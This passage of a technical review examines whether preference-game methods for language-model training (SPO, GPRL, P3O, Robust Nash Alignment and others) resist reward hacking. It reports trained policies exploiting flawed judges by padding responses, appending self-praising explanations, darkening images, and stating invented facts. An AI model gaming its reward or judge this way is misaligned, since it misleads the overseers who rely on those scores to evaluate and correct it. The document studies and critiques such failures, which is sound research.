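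The usual argument for preference games is that a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. Ahmed and colleagues measured how much this matters for PairRM. They collected three summaries for each of 1,000 prompts, one from the Nash-MD policy and one from each of two robust policies. PairRM compared every pair of summaries in both orders. They combined the two results to make the preferences antisymmetric, and adjusted the scale to fit human comparisons.

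The test uses log-odds, which under the Bradley-Terry model are the difference between two scores. The scores cancel when the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are added, so the sum is zero. A nonzero sum, S, measures how far the three comparisons depart from what one score per option would predict. Subtracting S/3 from each of the three log-odds gives the closest Bradley-Terry model by least squares.

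That correction averaged 0.384 in size and changed the preference probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Only 1.4 percent of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 25 percent expected if coin flips decided every comparison.

A triple without a cycle or a tie has a Condorcet winner, which is the equilibrium when there is no KL penalty. The closest single-score model ranks that response first unless its lead over a rival, in log-odds, is smaller than the correction. Ahmed and colleagues report that the log-odds had an average size of about 3, equivalent to a 95 percent preference, so a correction of 0.384 would rarely change which response ranks first. When it did, the loss in preference under PairRM would usually be small. For most of these triples, maximising a well-fitted score and solving the game should lead to the same summary.

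The difference could be larger in a real run. Close comparisons are the most likely to change the equilibrium, and a correction of 0.384 shifts a probability near 50 percent by 9.5 points. The KL penalty in this experiment was also weak. At τ = 0.005, a lead of 3.1 points multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 490, so the two methods could produce different summaries even though PairRM rates those summaries almost equally.

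A policy also chooses among far more than three responses. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so at a rate of 1.4 percent we would expect one or two cyclic triples. A cycle affects the unpenalised equilibrium only if it involves responses the equilibrium policy would use. The measured summaries came from three policies with the same starting model, whereas SPPO used PairRM for general instructions, where cycles may be more or less common.

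None of this affects PairRM's bias towards length. A single score can fully represent that bias, so reward training and a preference game would both favor padded responses.

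## How the guarantee is mistaken for resistance to reward hacking

Researchers who train models on pairwise comparisons often say that the approach helps against reward hacking. Most of their statements are narrower than they sound, and hardly anyone claims outright that an equilibrium policy cannot exploit the preference model. Readers can still conclude this because words like "robust" and "exploitation" suggest it, and some pairwise methods do produce fewer visible failures.

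### Training without a reward model

Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly, rather than a learned score, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They say this in a single sentence of their review of earlier work and support it with no theorem or experiment. It is not among the three key properties they list for their own method, which concern the range of preferences a model can represent, its sensitivity to the training data, and the diversity of the people it serves.

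Comparing responses in pairs may make reward hacking harder. A reward model scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two and may detect an invented fact in one summary because the other lacks it. That would make the judge more accurate and therefore harder to hack, but this has to be measured for each judge because it does not follow from the equilibrium.

Swamy and colleagues go further and describe SPO as an approach that "eliminates reward modeling". This is true in the setting they tested, where their program obtains a preference judgment on each new pair of behaviors and uses it directly, so there is no learned model to exploit. For a fixed dataset, however, they describe fitting a preference model to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, then running SPO as if the model's outputs were the true preferences. The learned preference model then takes the place of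 the reward model.

Training policies towards a Nash equilibrium of a preference game strictly generalises reward-based training, since any reward function defines a preference function. This is a reason to doubt that removing the reward model prevents reward hacking. When the Bradley-Terry formula converts a reward model's scores into preferences, the highest-scoring response is still the most preferred, so any exploitable reward model has a corresponding preference model that is also exploitable.

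SPO still uses a reward, which is each response's share of wins. Swamy and colleagues call this a policy-dependent reward model. The reward changes as the policy improves, but the policy is still trained to increase it, and if P̂ is faulty, the policy can do so by exploiting the faults.

A side experiment in the SPO paper shows why the difference between live and frozen judges matters. The reward model compared with SPO also received new verdicts throughout training, and performance consistently fell when that model was frozen partway through. The paper did not test SPO with a frozen preference model, which is the version that most resembles chatbot training.

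### A certificate of alignment

The wording most likely to mislead is in a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*. They call the equilibrium policy "resistant to exploitation by competing policies" and treat it as the aligned policy. They also write that a small duality gap provides "a formal certificate of approximate alignment".

The first phrase, read closely, is correct because it names competing policies as the exploiters, which is what exploitation means in game theory. Whether the second is correct depends on how alignment is defined. Cai and colleagues define it as not being dominated under the "induced preference relation", meaning whichever preferences supply the payoffs. They introduce those payoffs as human comparison probabilities, P*, and then say that a preference model, P̂, usually stands in for them. The certificate therefore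 covers human preferences if the payoffs are P*, but only the preference model's judgments if they come from P̂.

The survey's introduction lists reward hacking among the dangers and says the survey will state which assumptions the formal guarantees need. But the survey covers the step from human preferences to a learned model in only one sentence, and a reader who misses it will think the policy's guarantee applies to people's judgments rather than the learned model's.

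### What "robust" covers in SPO

Swamy and colleagues say that SPO is robust to intransitive, non-Markovian and noisy preferences. They tested it on each kind, mostly in simulated control tasks, and the results differ considerably.

The simplest test of *intransitive*, or cyclic, preferences used three groups of raters. Each group ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the equilibrium mixture almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while the policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing one option every time. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and preferences depended on where it finished. Each position lost to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, farther from the centre was better, so no position was best. Over the course of training, the robot swept out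 full circles, as expected of a solution that treats all directions alike.

A preference is *non-Markovian* if it depends on the history of a behavior and cannot be written as a sum of rewards for its individual moments. Here, the robot was supposed to collect as much reward as possible but stay under a limit during the last quarter of each run. SPO consistently learned to collect reward freely at first and hold back later, whereas the reward-trained policy often struggled to. This is an advantage for control tasks, but it transfers poorly to chatbots. The reward model failed because it had to assign a reward to each moment, whereas reward models for language usually score a whole response and can therefore already express a rule about its last paragraph.

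To simulate *noisy* preferences, Swamy and colleagues reversed verdicts at random with a fixed probability. SPO matched the reward-trained policy in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. They had expected this, because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise and SPO had no such step. They suggest a learned preference model might close the gap. That would be reasonable, but it would reintroduce a learned model with its own errors.

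The cyclic tests support the claim well and the noise tests support it in part, but neither kind involves a judge that is consistently wrong about some type of behavior. Nan and colleagues use the word "robustness" more carefully when they say that robustness to non-transitive preferences is a good motivation for preference games.

### Random flips and consistent mistakes

Random flips are a mild kind of error. Suppose a judge reverses each verdict with probability ε, independently every time. Its preference probabilities are then

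P̂(y ≻ y′) = (1 − ε) P*(y ≻ y′) + ε (1 − P*(y ≻ y′)),

which rearranges to

P̂(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) (P*(y ≻ y′) − 1/2).

Flips shrink every margin over one half by the same factor, which is 0.8 when the flip rate is 10 percent. In the example of the three summaries, people prefer the good summary to the exploit 95 percent of the time and to the ordinary summary 70 percent of the time. With the noisy judge, these rates fall to 86 and 66 percent. The good summary still beats both, so the equilibrium is still to write it every time. The weights in a cyclic equilibrium also stay the same, since they depend only on the ratios between margins. With a KL penalty, 10 percent flips are equivalent to making the penalty 25 percent stronger, so the policy stays somewhat closer to μ.

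When flips shrink a margin to 80 percent of its size, the learner needs roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons to detect it, which may partly explain why SPO fell behind in some environments.

A consistent mistake can move the equilibrium even when it is rare. The preference model that ranked the exploit first was wrong about the majority in only 0.2 percent of pairs drawn from μ, yet it moves the equilibrium entirely to the exploit. The noisy judge reverses verdicts fifty times as often but leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Averaging over more comparisons removes random flips, but it increases the learner's confidence in a consistent mistake. A policy can also learn to exploit a consistent mistake, because the same kind of response wins every time, which isn't true of random flips.

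Freezing a judge can turn the first kind of error into the second. Suppose the flips are random but happen once per pair, so the judge repeats any wrong answer whenever that pair comes up again. If one response truly beats each of 20 alternatives every time, and each pair has a 10 percent chance of a flip, the probability that the judge prefers at least one alternative is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A policy that tries many responses will find the ones that win because of flips. Noisy labels can leave errors of this kind in a trained network, where they are likely to be worse because the network treats similar responses alike, so one error about confident phrasing can affect thousands of responses.

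Swamy and colleagues leave how to handle uncertainty in learned preferences to future work. Ahmed and colleagues warn that methods that optimise against a single preference model can be brittle when preferences are noisy, differ between people, or shift after deployment.

### Turning scores into win rates

The best evidence that pairwise rewards reduce hacking in practice comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates a group of outputs for each prompt. An output's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

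When the reward was a score from UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the pictures grew unnaturally dark. With another scorer, HPSv2, the pictures became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. Pref-GRPO instead has a judge compare every pair of images in a group of eight, and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This is essentially SPO's reward, computed within a group. The dark and oversaturated styles did not appear with this reward.

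That comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so Wang and colleagues added a control. They kept UnifiedReward, used its scores to decide which image won each pair, and trained on the resulting win rates. The drift towards dark images was much weaker than when they trained on the scores directly. They conclude that relative comparison, rather than the better judge, is the main stabilising factor.

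The control is useful because it shows that the same flawed scorer can do more or less damage depending on how training uses its output. Learning less does not explain the reduced damage from training on win rates, because that policy ended with a slightly higher UnifiedReward score than the policy trained on the scores themselves (3.20 against 3.14).

Still, converting scores to win rates keeps the images in the same order. If UnifiedReward gives the darkest image in a group the highest score, that image wins all seven of its comparisons and receives the largest advantage. The equilibrium under these win rates is the image UnifiedReward scores highest, which is also the target of score maximisation, so the conversion does not remove the exploit.

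Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by what they call the *illusory advantage*. A scorer tends to give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation, because Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. If eight scores are evenly spaced, however closely, the best image gets an advantage of 1.53 whether or not the scores are converted to win rates.

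The conversion does help when one image stands out. If seven images have almost the same score and the eighth is a little higher, training on scores gives the eighth an advantage of about 2.65, while training on win rates gives it 1.53. A newly discovered exploit is likely to be such an outlier, so the conversion should slow its spread. But it might not keep the pictures from darkening in a much longer run, since smaller updates in the same direction can eventually add up to the same change.

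The judge also contributed more to the benchmark scores than the conclusion suggests. On UniGenBench, which tests how faithfully images follow their prompts, direct score training reached 63.62. Converting the scores to win rates added 0.70 points, and replacing UnifiedReward with the pairwise judge added another 5.14. Most of the gain in prompt following therefore came with the new judge, although the form of the reward clearly mattered for dark images.

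Three other scorers that were not used in training rated Pref-GRPO's images highest. But all three also rated the HPSv2-trained model's images, which Wang and colleagues describe as oversaturated, above the original model's, so they may share some of HPSv2's biases.

Wang and colleagues also describe their method as robust to small biases in the judge. When they tested this by flipping 10 percent of the pairwise verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above every score-trained model. A small drop is about what one would expect given what random flips do to an equilibrium, and it is little evidence that the method is robust to a judge that consistently favors dark pictures.

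### Pairwise judges for text

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim "exceptional resistance against reward hacking" for a method that trains language models to write creatively in Chinese. Their judge reads two texts, writes principles and a critique, and gives each text a score. For every prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the program picks one at random as the reference. Each response earns +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise.

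Jia and colleagues compared Writing-Zero with ordinary GRPO on a reward model, starting from the same language model. Early in training, some of the reward-trained policy's responses degenerated into gibberish. The policy also learned to append long explanations of how well it had met the user's request. These explanations averaged 417 units of length per response, against 58 for Writing-Zero, and its responses were 45 percent longer overall. The reward-trained policy still got the highest score of any model in the comparison on WritingBench, a public test, but Jia and colleagues struck out that score because they thought hacking had probably inflated it.

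The difference in behavior is large, and greater accuracy does not explain it. On two sets of writing comparisons, the pairwise judge agreed with the labels 57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 percent for the reward model. A judge that makes more errors can be safer to optimise if its errors are harder to find. This fits the theory, because average accuracy on a test set is a poor measure of accuracy on the responses a policy can move towards.

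But the two runs differ in more than the form of the comparison. The pairwise judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, was trained on a different and much smaller selection of data, and gives a reward of only +1 or −1. The program also discards any prompt for which nearly all responses win or nearly all lose. Jia and colleagues added this filter partly because the reference might contain superficial patterns to which the judge is overly sensitive. Any of these changes could have reduced the padding, so the experiment doesn't show how much pairwise judging contributed to the improvement.

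People also compared a second pair of policies, both trained from a model that had already learned to write from examples. The pairwise-trained policy won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120. If the two policies were equally good, the comparisons that weren't ties would split at least this unevenly nearly one time in five.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) similarly lists a lower risk of reward hacking among the benefits of its method, in which the judge compares each response with a known correct answer. The correct answer does give the judge information it would otherwise lack, but self-play would not provide that information.

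The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more cautious picture. It describes a judge that compared each answer with a fixed "anchor" response and chose one of five levels of preference. These verdicts worked better than separate scores, which squeezed each group of answers into about a quarter of the available range. The pairwise judge still preferred longer answers, so the developers subtracted a penalty for length. With the final recipe, results on held-out tests rose throughout training. An earlier recipe, which may have used a different judge, peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The judge's pairwise format is weaker evidence against reward hacking than the check with human raters, who gave a win rate of 56.3 percent against a rival model when internal tests had predicted 56.5.

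### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed claim of this kind. It argues that reward hacking happens because one number cannot represent the many dimensions of quality, so training ends up optimizing whichever dimension the number tracks most closely. Its method, GPRL, keeps several dimensions separate.

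GPRL uses a frozen *general preference model*, which assigns each response a point in each of several planes. If two responses have coordinates (a, b) and (c, d) in one plane, the first beats the second in that plane by bc − ad. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. Three responses spaced evenly on a circle around the origin form a cycle in which each beats the next. When there are three planes, they correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. GPRL compares each response with the rest of its group in every plane, rescales the results so that no plane dominates, and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt.

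Umer and colleagues prove that this structure can reject a policy that exploits one dimension if the policy's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain on the exploited one. Suppose all three dimensions have weight 1 and a padded answer gains 1.5 on the first. If it loses 0.8 on each of the other two, its total is −0.1 and training discourages it. If it loses only 0.4 on each, its total is 0.7 and training rewards it.

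The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the condition it assumes. A single score that gave the other qualities enough weight would reject the same answer. More importantly, the preference model determines what counts as a gain or a loss, so an invented fact that reads smoothly loses nothing on the accuracy dimension if the model fails to detect that it is false. The proposition describes a balance among the preference model's own judgments and does not involve P*.

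GPRL also monitors drift by recording how much the responses differ on each dimension at the start of training. If the differences later concentrate on one dimension, GPRL reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. This can catch an exploit that shows up on one dimension, but an exploit that improves a response's standing on all three would leave the balance unchanged.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, and its responses were 15 percent shorter. Because it won more often with shorter responses, the GPRL policy was probably not padding them, but it might still have been exploiting another bias that its preference model shares with GPT-4-Turbo.

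The same experiments directly test whether a pairwise model is enough by itself. Umer and colleagues also trained policies with SPPO and GPO (general preference optimization), a similar iterative method. They ran each method with a Bradley-Terry model and with a general preference model, both fitted to the same dataset, at two sizes.

| Method and judge size | Length-controlled win rate: Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled win rate: general preference | Increase in response length with the general model |
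|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

In all four cases, the more expressive judge led to longer responses and a lower length-controlled win rate, while the ordinary win rate rose. So moving from a single score to general preferences, which is supposed to help, made the padding worse. One plausible reason is that a more flexible model can be wrong in more ways, though the experiment does not test this.

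GPRL's protection must therefore come largely from what it adds to the preference model. When Umer and colleagues rescaled all the dimensions together instead of separately, responses grew by about a third and the win rate fell by 4 points. Switching off the drift monitor made almost no difference after one pass through the training prompts, but lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five. Without the monitor, performance peaked and then declined, as it did with an ordinary reward model.

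The GPRL paper acknowledges that GPRL cannot recover a quality that the preference model fails to represent, and that its rescaling will "faithfully amplify" the model's existing biases. The paper does not claim that GPRL eliminates reward hacking. The abstract refers to resisting reward hacking over long runs, so a reader who stops there would miss these limits.

### When the reading is partly right

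Some reward hacking comes from forcing preferences into a single score, and a preference game can prevent it. In the cyclic table, for example, fitted scores put A first when B makes up half of the training data, however many labels engineers collect. If they later use the same reward model to train a policy that mostly writes C, training will move the policy towards A, which raises the score even though people prefer the old responses two times in three.

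A preference model fitted to the same data can represent all three comparisons correctly. Self-play would then lead to the even mixture, which ties with C. The game prevents reward hacking in this case because P̂ correctly represents the cycle, which the scores could not do. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such cycles are, and Ahmed and colleagues found few in PairRM's judgments.

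The reading is also right when the judge is accurate on every response that the policy and its opponents can produce. In chess, for example, the rules determine who has won, so there is no learned judge to exploit, and a program that no opponent can beat is good at chess. The success of self-play in such games probably makes the claim about language models seem more plausible than it is.

In a few language tasks, the better answer can be determined almost as reliably as the winner of a chess game. If a program may only choose among five prepared answers to a question, people can compare all ten pairs, and the equilibrium of that small game reflects their preferences as far as the sample of people allows. If an automatic checker can settle which of two answers is better, it can decide the winner as the rules do in chess. Open-ended writing has neither a small set of answers nor such a checker.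 A KL penalty does not limit the set, because it only penalizes the policy for departing from μ, and the policy can still give any response that μ could.

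## Games that allow for errors in the preference model

The Nash methods treat every entry of P̂ alike, whether it rests on thousands of labels or on none. A pessimistic game replaces P̂ with an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every preference function that is still plausible given the labels. It looks for the policy that solves

max over π, min over π′, min over P in U of P(π ≻ π′).

The policy now has to do well against every opponent and under every function in U. If P* is one of those functions, the policy's worst result over U is a lower limit on its win rate when people judge. An ordinary equilibrium gives no such limit, because its definition does not involve P*.

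Gupta and colleagues fit P̂ to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, then define U as the set of all preference functions whose average loss on those pairs is within a fixed amount of P̂'s. Functions in U must therefore nearly agree on pairs with many labels, but they may disagree completely on a pair with none.

### Why one policy can no longer play both sides

Suppose U allows any probability from 40 to 70 percent that people prefer y to y′. The worst-case win rate is then 40 percent for a player that writes y and 30 percent for a player that writes y′. In the ordinary game, the two players' win rates add up to 100 percent, so whatever one player loses, the other gains, but these worst-case rates add up to only 70 percent.

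The proof that SPO needs only one learner relies on gains and losses cancelling. They do not cancel in the pessimistic game, because the preference function is chosen from U to favor the opponent. The policy has to do well under every function in U, while the opponent needs only one function under which it wins. The two roles generally have different solutions, so a program that uses a copy of the policy as the opponent does not solve this game. The policy's guaranteed win rate can also fall below one half.

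### A response that nobody has labelled

Gupta and colleagues use an example with three responses to show an odd consequence of requiring safety against every opponent. The labels leave no doubt that people always prefer y₁ to y₂. No labelled pair contains y₃, so U allows y₃ any win rate against y₁ or y₂.

A policy that always writes y₁ has a worst-case win rate of zero, because the opponent can always write y₃ and U contains a function under which y₃ always wins. Against that opponent and that function, a policy π can at best tie, by writing y₃ itself, so its win rate is half of π(y₃). If the opponent instead always writes y₁, under a function that always puts y₁ above y₃, the policy's win rate is half of π(y₁). Since π(y₁) and π(y₃) add up to at most 1, the smaller of these win rates is at most 25 percent. The only policy that reaches 25 percent writes y₁ half the time and y₃ half the time.

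The pessimistic policy therefore puts half its probability on y₃, a response that nobody has evaluated. If people in fact always prefer y₁ to y₃, a policy that always writes y₁ would beat the pessimistic policy 75 percent of the time. A language model can write vastly more than nine unlabelled responses, but even with nine, the pessimistic policy would by the same argument put equal probability on y₁ and each of the nine, and always writing y₁ could beat it 95 percent of the time.

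Pessimism about rewards does not have this problem, because an unlabelled response gets a low worst-case score and the policy avoids it. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, and training found a good policy far from μ. In a preference game, however, the opponent can produce the unlabelled response, so the policy has to account for it.

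Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover. In their example, the opponent can then write only y₁ or y₂. A policy that always writes y₁ ties with y₁ and beats y₂, so it wins at least half the time under every function in U, and there is no reason for it to write y₃.

The three summaries from earlier show how this works when the data contain a few labels for the exploit e. P̂ gives e a 55 percent win rate over the good summary g, but people prefer e to g only 5 percent of the time. Suppose the labels are consistent with any win rate for e from 5 to 60 percent over g and from 10 to 65 percent over o, while the comparison of g with o is certain.

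| Game | How often the policy writes e | Human win rate against g |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium under P̂ | 100% | 5% |
| Pessimistic, any opponent | 18% | 42% |
| Pessimistic, opponents that write only g or o | 0% | 50% |

Even plain pessimism removes most of the exploit here, because U contains functions under which e does badly. The resulting policy still writes e 18 percent of the time, because this protects against an opponent that writes e.

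### The guarantee against covered policies

With many possible responses, a sharp line between covered and uncovered ones is impractical. Gupta and colleagues instead define a set of covered policies with a constant C, which is at least 1. For any two policies π and π′ in that set, and any two functions P₁ and P₂ in U,

average of (P₁ − P₂)² when π plays π′ ≤ C × average of (P₁ − P₂)² over data pairs.

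Each data pair here consists of two independent responses from the *data policy*, which generated the labelled responses. So if the plausible functions nearly agree on the data, they must also nearly agree on any match between covered policies. A policy satisfies the condition if it gives no response more than √C times that response's probability under the data policy.

The bound also uses ε, a limit on how far any two functions in U can differ on average over data pairs. If U contains P*, then for every covered opponent π′ the solution π of the restricted game satisfies, with the KL penalty left out,

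P*(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε).

At C = 4 and ε = 0.0025, the guaranteed win rate is 30 percent. A tighter proof removes the factor of 2 and raises the guarantee to 40 percent by directly using the fact that the square of a difference smaller than 1 is no larger than the difference itself.

The argument has three steps. The policy's true win rate is at least its worst case over U, because U contains P*. That worst case is at least as good as the worst case of the best covered policy, because that policy was also available in the pessimistic game. The best covered policy wins at least half of its human comparisons with other covered policies, and the functions in U differ only slightly on those comparisons.

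None of these steps requires the data to cover the trained policy. The earlier bounds for a frozen P̂ did require this, and preference hacking breaks that requirement because it moves the policy towards responses that the data cover badly. Here, the policy gains from such a move only if the new responses also do well under the least favourable plausible function. The data cover the data policy, so the bound also limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the data policy.

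The guarantee does not extend to opponents that the data do not cover. An ordinary, excellent response missing from the data could still beat the policy easily. When the data support comparing the equilibrium policy with every opponent, *Beyond Pessimism* obtains guarantees from the KL penalty instead. The restricted game is meant for the more common case in which the data do not support all of these comparisons.

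### P3O

Gupta and colleagues turn the restricted game into a training program called P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimization). It starts with the policy and the opponent at μ and the preference model at P̂, then repeats four steps:

1. The policy and the opponent each write a response. The opponent is a moving average of past policies, and a setting α can blend it with the data policy.
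2. The program changes the policy so that it wins more often under the current preference model, with a KL penalty as usual.
3. It changes the preference model so that the policy wins less often, but charges a price λ for departing from P̂ on data pairs.
4. It moves the opponent slightly towards the new policy.

The preference model is therefore no longer fixed. The penalty for changing it is small where there are few data and large where there are many. Suppose the preference model could adjust each pair separately, and P̂ gives e a 60 percent chance of beating g. At λ = 32, the value used for summaries, the adversarial model lowers this only to about 59 percent if the pair comes up under the policy as often as it does in the data. If the pair comes up a thousand times as often, the estimate falls to about 2 percent. A policy that moves towards a rare exploit thus loses most of the advantage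 that P̂ gave that exploit.

A variant called PRPO does the same with a Bradley-Terry reward model in place of the general preference model.

The program follows the theorem only loosely. It replaces the restriction on opponents with a penalty, and it maximises an upper bound on the pessimistic objective, so a high bound does not ensure a high objective. In the language-model runs, Gupta and colleagues also set α to zero, reasoning that μ and the data policy were similar. They set the KL penalty to 0.00001, which is too weak to keep any opponent near μ. In practice, the opponent is limited because it consists of the policy's own recent versions.

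If the policy stops changing, its moving average catches up with it. Two identical policies tie under every antisymmetric preference function, so the adversarial model can no longer gain by departing from P̂, and the penalty λ pulls it back. P3O can therefore still settle at the ordinary equilibrium under P̂ when α is zero. A run may end elsewhere, because the pull is weak on pairs that are rare in the data. But since P3O can settle there, the case for it rests more on its experiments than on the bound.

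### What P3O achieved

Gupta and colleagues first tested the exact objective on games with three responses, where brute-force search could solve it. They drew 500 labelled pairs from policies that gave one of the responses 0 to 20 percent of the time. When people disliked this rare response and it was very scarce in the data, the restricted game did consistently well. When people liked it, the ordinary equilibrium could do better, because a few labels were enough to show that the response was good, and pessimism held back the restricted game's policy.

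On Reddit summaries, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates against μ than REINFORCE, DPO or Nash-EMA, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Their win rates did not fall over 20,000 training steps. Their summaries settled at about the average length of the summaries people preferred in the data, while the other methods' summaries became much longer. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods under the preference or reward model used in training, but lower under Gemini. P3O also did better than PRPO, which is some evidence that a general preference model is useful once training guards against its errors.

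P3O might have avoided the padding simply by staying closer to μ, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it did. According to the main text, REINFORCE ended closer to μ on summaries despite its padding, but a figure caption says that the pessimistic methods were consistently closer. If the main text is right, P3O moved further from μ than REINFORCE and still avoided the padding, which a limit on distance alone could not explain.

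As helpful assistants, the P3O and PRPO policies avoided most of the padding and used lists only where they suited the question. P3O's policy told the user who thanked the assistant for photos of a lake that they were welcome and that it was glad to help. Whether the pessimistic policies beat Nash-EMA's depended on whether Gemini's instructions discouraged verbosity. The pessimistic policies also sometimes stated falsehoods as fact, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. This is unsurprising, because a response with an invented fact can look much like the responses in the data, and the functions in U need not differ on it.

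An engineer also has to choose λ, which sets the strength of the pessimism. For summarization, Gupta and colleagues tried seven values between 1 and 64 and kept the one that did best with Gemini as the judge. An engineer without a trustworthy outside judge could not choose λ this way.

### Robust Nash Alignment

In *Robust Nash Alignment*, Ahmed and colleagues solve a similar game with a different uncertainty set. For a prompt with a fixed list of responses, their set contains every preference function p that satisfies

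Σ over pairs [p log(p/P̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − P̂))] ≤ ρ.

Each term is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with p's probability for that pair and one with P̂'s. The radius ρ limits the total across all pairs, and the adversary can divide that total among them or use it all on one. Turning a 53 percent preference into a tie requires a divergence of about 0.002, compared with about 0.22 for an 80 percent preference. The method therefore protects mainly against equilibria that depend on a narrow majority, a weakness that Ahmed and colleagues call "fragile consensus".

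The set behind P3O, from Gupta and colleagues, is wide where labels are scarce. The KL ball measures deviations from P̂ in the same way for every pair, however many labels the pair has, so it does not single out the responses on which P̂ is most likely to be badly wrong. The opponent may also choose any response on the list, whether or not the data cover it.

Solving the game is hard because the adversary chooses the opponent's policy and the preference function together. The payoff multiplies one by the other, so the problem is not convex, and the usual minimax theorem does not apply. Ahmed and colleagues solve a substitute with four players:

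- the policy, which maximises its win rate minus the KL penalty;
- an opponent with a policy of its own;
- a preference function, which starts at P̂ and changes to make the policy lose;
- a multiplier γ, which sets the price for departing from P̂.

The multiplier rises when the preference function exceeds the budget ρ and falls when it is below ρ. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the substitute overstates the policy's worst-case value by at most a small error that they can control. They also prove that the policy averaged over T steps has a worst-case value within ργ_min plus a term of order 1/√T of the best possible, where γ_min is the smallest multiplier they allow.

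The second term can make the guarantee empty. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), so ργ_min is at least ρ/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, values from one of the paper's experiments, this lower bound is 1, as large as the whole range of win rates. The term disappears if we also assume that the best multiplier always lies in the allowed range, but the experiments don't establish this.

### What happened at different radii

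Ahmed and colleagues' first experiment uses 60 small games with three responses each. A beats B narrowly, by 1.5 to 4 points over one half. B beats C and C beats A by 25 to 40 points. Without a KL penalty, the rule about margins gives A and B almost half of the probability each and C only about 5 percent. If the narrow majority is wrong and B really beats A, B beats both alternatives, so writing A almost half the time is a mistake.

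At radius 0.2, ordinary Nash training ended about 0.032 below the best possible worst-case value, and robust training ended within 0.0014 of it. When Ahmed and colleagues trained and evaluated at the same radius, the robust policy did better than the ordinary one in all 60 games. It closed 91 percent of the gap between the ordinary policy and the best possible value at radius 0.1, 96 percent at 0.2 and 97 percent at 0.4.

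The radius can be too large as well as too small, because training against large errors makes a policy do worse when the errors are small. A policy trained at radius 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary one when the preferences could shift by only 0.05 or 0.1, and at 0.05 it did worse in every game. The gains are also modest. Even at radius 0.4, robust training raised the worst-case value by only 0.049.

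Ahmed and colleagues intended the adversary in these games to be able to reverse the narrow majority but not the wide ones. But under their formula, a budget of 0.2 is enough to reverse margins up to about 0.29, which includes roughly a quarter of the wide majorities. Part of the benefit may therefore come from hedging against changes other than the reversal of the narrow majority.

A second experiment used 8,000 film-review prompts with eight continuations each and three simulated groups of raters, who favored detail, brevity or balance. Ahmed and colleagues altered the combined preferences at random. The robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with the ordinary one under 77 to 99 percent of the altered preferences, depending on the radii. The share was highest for the smallest alterations, which is puzzling if the policy won because it was robust. An exact equilibrium policy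 can lose under P̂ only to a policy further from μ, so the robust policy may have won partly because it had moved further from μ, or because the ordinary training had not converged.

### Summaries with outside judges

For the Reddit summaries, Ahmed and colleagues trained robust policies with PairRM as the nominal judge, at radii of 0.01 and 0.05. DeepSeek, Gemma and Nemotron models then compared each robust policy with Nash-MD on 1,000 prompts. The robust policies won five of the six comparisons, with win rates from 58 to 73 percent, and tied the other at 49 percent. Neither radius was better for every judge.

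Repeating the test with a Bradley-Terry judge and adding a second language model gave twelve more comparisons. With a margin of error of about 3 points, the robust policies won eight, tied three and lost one. Training with an adversarial preference function therefore usually helped, but less reliably than the six comparisons with PairRM suggest.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not test the guarantee. The theorems concern a short list of responses and exact updates, but the language-model version samples one pair at a time. Its adversary is a small network that receives seven numbers about the two summaries instead of their text. It can use only those numbers to make PairRM's outputs less favorable, so if an invented fact leaves all seven unchanged, the adversary cannot treat a summary containing it differently from an accurate one.

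Each outside judge supplies a single set of preferences, so the judges do not measure a worst case either, and nobody measured whether those preferences lie within the radius used in training. A win under DeepSeek is evidence that the policy did not depend entirely on PairRM's preferences, but it does not guarantee a win rate over the whole ball.

### Risk-sensitive games

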